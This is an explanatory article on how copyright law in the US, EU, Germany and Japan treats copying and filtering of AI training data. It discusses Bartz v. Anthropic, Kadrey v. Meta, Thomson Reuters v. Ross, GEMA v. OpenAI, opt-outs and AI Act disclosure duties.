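A developer copies a work several times on the way to a finished model, and a court can judge each copy separately.

| Act | Example | Does filtering before training help? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Downloading a pirate library | Only if the filter stops the download |
| Storing | Keeping raw files after choosing the training text | Only if the developer also deletes the raw files |
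| Training | Cleaning, tokenising and learning from a novel | Yes, for each work the filter catches |
| Output | An assistant that prints pages of the novel | Usually, unless other copies stay in the corpus |

Most filters run on text the developer has already downloaded, so they can't prevent the first copy. This is true even of a URL blocklist if the developer applies it to Common Crawl files. A company with its own crawler can avoid making that copy by not fetching the page.

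A copyright owner who sues over training has to show that the developer copied the work, so a developer who left it out of the corpus has a good defense. Any republished copies that the filter missed weaken that defense.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

US developers mostly rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and how the use affects the market for it. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

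In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections, Books3, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, scanned them and threw away the paper. Staff chose books for training from this library and kept the rest.

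Alsup found that training was fair use. He treated the working copy of each book, the cleaned copy, the tokenised copy and any copy memorised by the model as parts of one highly transformative use. He found it reasonable to copy whole books because training needs so much text. The plaintiffs argued that the models would produce a flood of competing books, but Alsup thought this was no different from complaining about "training schoolchildren to write well".

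Alsup's reasoning depended partly on what users could see. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised books almost word for word. But the authors who sued didn't allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy, and Anthropic used software to filter Claude's output. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if the output had been infringing. The filter therefore helped Anthropic's defence even though the protected books were still in the training data.

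The scanned books were also lawful, for the narrower reason that each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic had paid for. Alsup held that the pirated library was not lawful, because a permanent general-purpose library needed its own justification. Anthropic had kept the pirated books even after it grew wary of training on them.

Filtering can thus leave a developer worse off if the developer keeps the books it filtered out, because it can't use training to justify storing books it has decided not to train on. Deleting the files might not be enough to avoid liability either. Alsup doubted that pirating books available for sale could ever be excused, even if a company immediately used the copies for training and then discarded them, though he didn't need to settle that question to decide the case. Buying a book later wouldn't cancel liability for the earlier download, but it might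 reduce the damages.

This reasoning poses less legal risk to developers who use an ordinary web crawl. Alsup distinguished his case from an earlier one in which a search engine had copied pirated images incidentally while indexing the whole web. A crawl that picks up a pirated chapter by accident is more like the search engine's copying than like a deliberate download of LibGen. But he didn't rule on web pages, so this is only an inference.

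### The $1.5 billion settlement

Judge Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement was the largest known copyright payout in US history, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'* (2026). The court gave final approval in July 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.

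The deal works out at about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. That is far fewer than seven million because many files were duplicates or contained books without the copyright registration needed to qualify. US law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages for 480,000 books could therefore have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion.

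The authors suing Anthropic had proposed a class of copyright owners whose books it had pirated, whether or not it trained on them. Filtering every pirated book out of the training data would therefore not have reduced the number of claims, though Anthropic could have avoided them all by not downloading the books.

The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It released the company only from claims about past conduct, not from claims about its models' outputs. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling. The settlement amount is also little guide to what a company might owe for training itself.

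### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for a developer, but for different reasons. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued Meta for training Llama on their books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Chhabria found fair use both in training on the books and in downloading them from pirate libraries. He considered the downloads in light of their eventual purpose, whereas Alsup had treated Anthropic's library as a separate use. The judges thus disagree about whether lawful training can excuse downloading from an unlawful source.

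They also disagree about competition. Chhabria thought a model could harm authors by filling the market with similar books, even if it never copied a sentence. This theory is called market dilution. He suggested that established authors might lose little but that newcomers could go unnoticed, as Publishers Weekly reports. The plaintiffs in his case lost because they had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. He expected plaintiffs with better evidence to win such cases often.

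Under this theory, preventing verbatim output isn't enough. A developer could deduplicate its corpus, use the Goldfish loss and block every quotation, and still lose because its model writes competing romances. Leaving an author's books out of the corpus would protect the developer against a claim by that author, since there would be no copying to excuse. But a model trained on other people's romances could still compete with that author's books.

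The plaintiffs also argued, unsuccessfully, that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had deprived them of licensing income. Heather Meeker's *Meta Wins Partial Summary Judgment in AI Infringement Claim* (2025) quotes Chhabria's answer that Llama couldn't generate enough of their books "to matter", and that they weren't entitled to a market for training licences. The finding about output concerns the plaintiffs' books, so it wouldn't necessarily protect Meta against the copyright owner of a book that a Llama model can reproduce almost in full. Researchers later showed that a Llama model could do this with the first Harry Potter novel.

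One claim survived the ruling. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* notes that the authors could still sue over Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks. Software for such networks usually uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest, so a developer may distribute pirated books as well as copy them. Filtering the corpus later can't undo any such distribution. A trial on the remaining issues was scheduled as of July 2026, according to the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026).

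### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. The developer, Ross Intelligence, had built a search engine for court opinions to compete with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. The opinions themselves are not copyrighted.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how the headnotes got into the training data. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, and the contractor's staff turned thousands of headnotes into questions. A trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the questions and the underlying opinions. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and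 so unlike the opinion, that he found copying beyond reasonable dispute.

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. It held that headnotes are original enough for copyright, and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair use because its purpose was highly similar and Ross aimed to compete directly.

Clean output alone doesn't make training lawful. Ross's product never showed users a headnote, only passages from judicial opinions that anyone may copy, so a filter on its output would have found nothing to remove. Excluding Westlaw's site from a web crawl wouldn't have helped either, because the headnotes reached Ross in memos written by a contractor. Ross needed to check the memos against the headnotes, much as the trial judge later did.

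Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The court stressed that Ross's system didn't generate text, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens chatbot makers too. Mills reads the ruling as excluding fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That goes well beyond the court's summary of its own holding, which rests on direct competition for a similar purpose. Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court shouldn't have protected the headnotes at all.

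### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next major US ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined cases of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. He has since accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

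The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York Times copyright case. It told the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

The case could also clarify what an opt-out means in US law, which has no statute on the subject. In an October brief, the news publishers argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had no implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). An implied licence is permission a court infers from an owner's conduct. A developer might argue that a publisher consented by leaving its site open to crawlers. That would be much harder to argue about a site whose robots.txt refused them, so honouring refusals would at least remove the cases where this defence is weakest.

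However, a robots.txt refusal has little force as a barrier. US law separately prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to a work. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI did this by ignoring robots.txt, but Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Publishers still make such claims, and according to Mills, Canadian news publishers included one in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026.

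More cases are coming. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of US litigation, had reached case number 139 by the end of August. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new suits that month. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) sees growing agreement among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other issues, so developers can't yet rely on fair use to cover copyrighted material that their filters miss.

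### When cleaning removes the copyright notice

Cleaning a corpus can itself lead to a lawsuit. Section 1202(b) of US copyright law prohibits intentionally removing "copyright management information", such as the author's name, the title or a copyright notice. The owner must also show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would enable or conceal infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so removing this information from 1,000 articles could cost $2.5 million to $25 million. Owners can sue even if they never registered their copyright, which makes the rule attractive to news sites.

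Text extraction routinely removes copyright notices. For example, an extraction program may delete the line "© 2024 Example News. All rights reserved" from the end of a page, along with the menus and adverts. Several news publishers have accused OpenAI of using tools that removed such notices from their articles. Developers usually do this to get cleaner text rather than to hide anything, so the dispute is mostly about what the developer knew.

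Courts first disagreed about whether owners could sue. In 2024 a New York judge dismissed a claim by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI because it hadn't shown a concrete injury. In February 2025 another judge of the same court let a claim by the news site The Intercept proceed, reasoning that removing copyright information interferes with a kind of property right. In Kadrey the next month, Chhabria agreed with the Intercept ruling, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) explains. The writers suing Meta alleged that it had stripped copyright lines from books so that Llama's output wouldn't reveal its sources. Chhabria considered this a reasonable inference, though not a strong one.

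Chhabria rejected the claim over stripped copyright notices in a second order, also titled *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, which Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, dates to 27 June. Chhabria had already found that training was fair use, so there was no infringement for the missing notices to conceal. If other courts follow this reasoning, the legal risk from stripping notices will depend on whether the fair-use defence succeeds. A developer who loses on fair use could face claims for both infringement and stripped notices.

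The August map lists two related cases on appeal, Raw Story in New York and a case against GitHub in California. In the GitHub case, programmers complain that an AI coding assistant reproduced their code without its licence terms. The trial judge thought section 1202(b) applied only to identical copies. If the appeals court agrees, slightly altered output wouldn't violate the section.

Developers can reduce this risk with little extra work by saving each page's copyright notice, author and URL in a separate record before they extract the text. No court has said this is enough, but it would make an accusation of concealment harder to support. It also helps filters like EngGPT2's, which use copyright notices as clues and fail if another program has already deleted them.

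### Deleted datasets

Deleting a risky dataset can also create legal problems. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on two book collections, Books1 and Books2, which it deleted in 2022. Authors suing the company suspect that the books came from LibGen and want to know why it deleted them. OpenAI tried to keep its internal messages about the deletion confidential as legal advice, but in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand them over. OpenAI said it would appeal. Meta has faced similar suspicion. According to the law firm McKool Smith, the authors in Kadrey said Meta had claimed that some datasets did not exist when they did.

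Plaintiffs want evidence that infringement was wilful, because that multiplies the maximum damages by five. A message saying that a collection is pirated and should disappear could help their case more than the collection would. A court can also penalise a company for destroying evidence if it deletes data after it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

Missing records may hurt a developer in court. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Anthropic resisted saying which books it had copied for training, and it produced and then withdrew a spreadsheet on its data mixtures. Judge Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against the company. A developer that removes protected text therefore needs to log what it removed, when and under which rule, or it may be unable to prove that a work was never in the training run.

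These demands conflict, because a complete archive of deleted books would be the sort of library that Alsup condemned. Keeping a list of titles, addresses and hashes instead would avoid most of that problem. Once a dispute has begun, the court has to decide what happens to the files themselves.

### Europe's text-and-data-mining exception

EU law has a written rule where US law has a flexible test. The Copyright Directive of 2019 defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out of it. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining, including companies, on three conditions:

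- the developer has lawful access to the work
- it keeps the copies only as long as the mining requires
- the owner has not expressly reserved the right, which for online content means by machine-readable means or something similar

The third condition gives opt-outs their legal force. An EU developer who keeps opted-out pages loses the exception for those pages, whereas a US developer who removes them gains some protection against an argument that may or may not succeed. A pirated book is unlikely to meet the first condition, even if its author never opted out. Archiving the unfiltered crawl forever is risky under the second condition, as it is in the US.

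The directive doesn't settle whether a developer must follow the refusals in force at the time of the crawl or the current ones. Following the current ones is safer, because extracting text from a 2015 snapshot today creates a new copy.

### What counts as machine-readable

The best-known case on opt-outs concerns an image downloaded during filtering. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of links to captioned images. It downloaded each image and used software to check whether the caption fitted. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of these downloads. The website that carried his picture banned automated programs in its terms of use, which were written in ordinary English.

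LAION won in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research. The judges also suggested, without having to decide, that a refusal written in plain language might count as machine-readable, since AI can now read it. Hamburg's higher court upheld the result in December 2025, but found that software in 2021 couldn't have acted reliably on the refusal's wording, so the commercial exception also covered the download. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

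The case shows that checking a work in order to filter it can require a copy, and that the copy needs its own legal basis. The case also matters for text, because far more websites restrict crawling in their terms of service than in robots.txt. If restrictions written in prose don't count, most of those refusals have no effect under Article 4. But the higher court's reasoning depends on what software could do in 2021. Models can now summarise contracts, and a company that sells one would find it hard to argue that a machine can't understand a written refusal of AI training.

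Even a robots.txt refusal may be too narrow. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that a publisher that had blocked several AI crawlers by name had not reserved its rights against a media-monitoring company whose bot it hadn't listed. A developer who relies on that ruling may be acting legally but against the owner's clear wishes.

### GEMA v. OpenAI and Like Company v. Google

The mining exception may cover making a corpus but not training a model that memorises parts of it. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them. The judges reasoned that the exception covers copies made to analyse text, and that memorising a song goes beyond analysis.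 They also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output. The ruling wasn't final, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

On this view, an output filter doesn't solve the problem because the infringing copy is in the parameters, so the developer has to prevent memorisation. Alsup also assumed that models store copies of what they memorise, but reached the opposite legal result. In the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, however, England's High Court held in November 2025 that an image generator's parameters neither store nor reproduce the pictures it learned from, and so aren't an infringing copy.

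In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles in too much detail. In 2025 the Hungarian court hearing the case asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a chatbot involves reproduction, whether the mining exception covers it, and whether the provider is liable when a user's prompt leads the chatbot to display part of an article. The Court of Justice's interpretation binds national courts across the EU, so it takes precedence over the views of the judges in Hamburg and Munich.

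Removal might not help Google much in such a dispute, since a chatbot with web search can still fetch the article.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act adds duties that apply whether or not anyone sues. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and following opt-outs under Article 4 of the copyright directive. They must also publish a summary of their training content. Openly released models are exempt from some of the act's documentation requirements but not from these two duties.

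| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Both duties begin for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce them, with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The act's preamble states that its copyright duty should apply to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Courts may not fully accept this, because copyright normally depends on the law of the country where the copying happened.

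Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU AI Act promise to follow robots.txt, avoid piracy sites, take measures against infringing output and give rights holders a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Under the official template for summarizing training data, providers list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, and smaller companies list fewer. A rights holder can learn from this list that a site was a major source, but not whether a particular article remained after filtering.

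California also has a disclosure law, the Training Data Transparency Act. Since January 2026, it has required developers to state whether their datasets contain copyrighted material, which almost any web corpus does. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) counts the act among the first wave of AI rules aimed at what goes into models.

Disclosure gives developers a reason to filter however courts rule on fair use, but it also creates a new risk. If a company says in its training-data summary that it excludes opted-out sites and piracy markets, copyright owners can test that claim, and the company will have made a false statement if its filter misses too much.

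### Japan's rule

Japan allows more than the EU does. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let people use a work, even commercially, if their purpose isn't to "enjoy" the ideas or feelings it expresses. Analysing a novel to train a general model usually qualifies. The law has no opt-out, so training isn't unlawful merely because the copyright holder refuses permission.

The exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. According to 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, if a publisher sells a database for analysis, copying it without paying could cause such harm. The agency adds that bypassing a robots.txt block might also cause it if the block suggests that the owner plans to sell the content as a database of this kind. The exception also does not cover training a model to reproduce a particular author's expression,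 because the purpose then includes enjoyment.

A Japanese developer could therefore filter out paid databases and works it doesn't want the model to imitate, and keep most ordinary web pages. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and the developer can still face claims over the same model in other countries where it offers the model.

### Is an opt-out a fair burden?

Rights holders object that an opt-out reverses the normal rule of copyright, under which a person who wants to copy a work has to ask and the owner doesn't have to do anything. An opt-out makes every novelist and local newspaper keep track of crawlers run by companies they may never have heard of, and it comes too late for text already collected. According to Hendrix, the talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation told Stein's court that licences for AI training are workable, although they officially took no side. Publishers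 can also point to the facts of Bartz. Anthropic emailed major publishers about licences in 2024 and let the conversations lapse, while another large technology company soon reached a deal with one of those publishers.

Developers reply that they can't negotiate with the owners of billions of pages, most of whom would earn next to nothing. Anthropic argued in Bartz that such bargaining would cost more than it was worth, and that companies would therefore stop either dealing with rights holders or developing the technology. Many developers don't accept that they need permission. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, maintains in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training is fair use. On that view, developers who honour opt-outs in the US do so as a courtesy, and the law places no burden on owners to opt out.

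Supporters of opt-in and opt-out rules are each partly right, because they have different copyright owners in mind. It is practical to ask a large publisher for permission first, because it has lawyers, a registered catalogue and work that developers would pay for. Asking is impractical for an abandoned blog, and a rule that required permission would remove most of the everyday writing that openly licensed corpora already lack. Opt-out is hardest to defend for owners between these extremes, such as an author whose chapters appear on sites she doesn't control.
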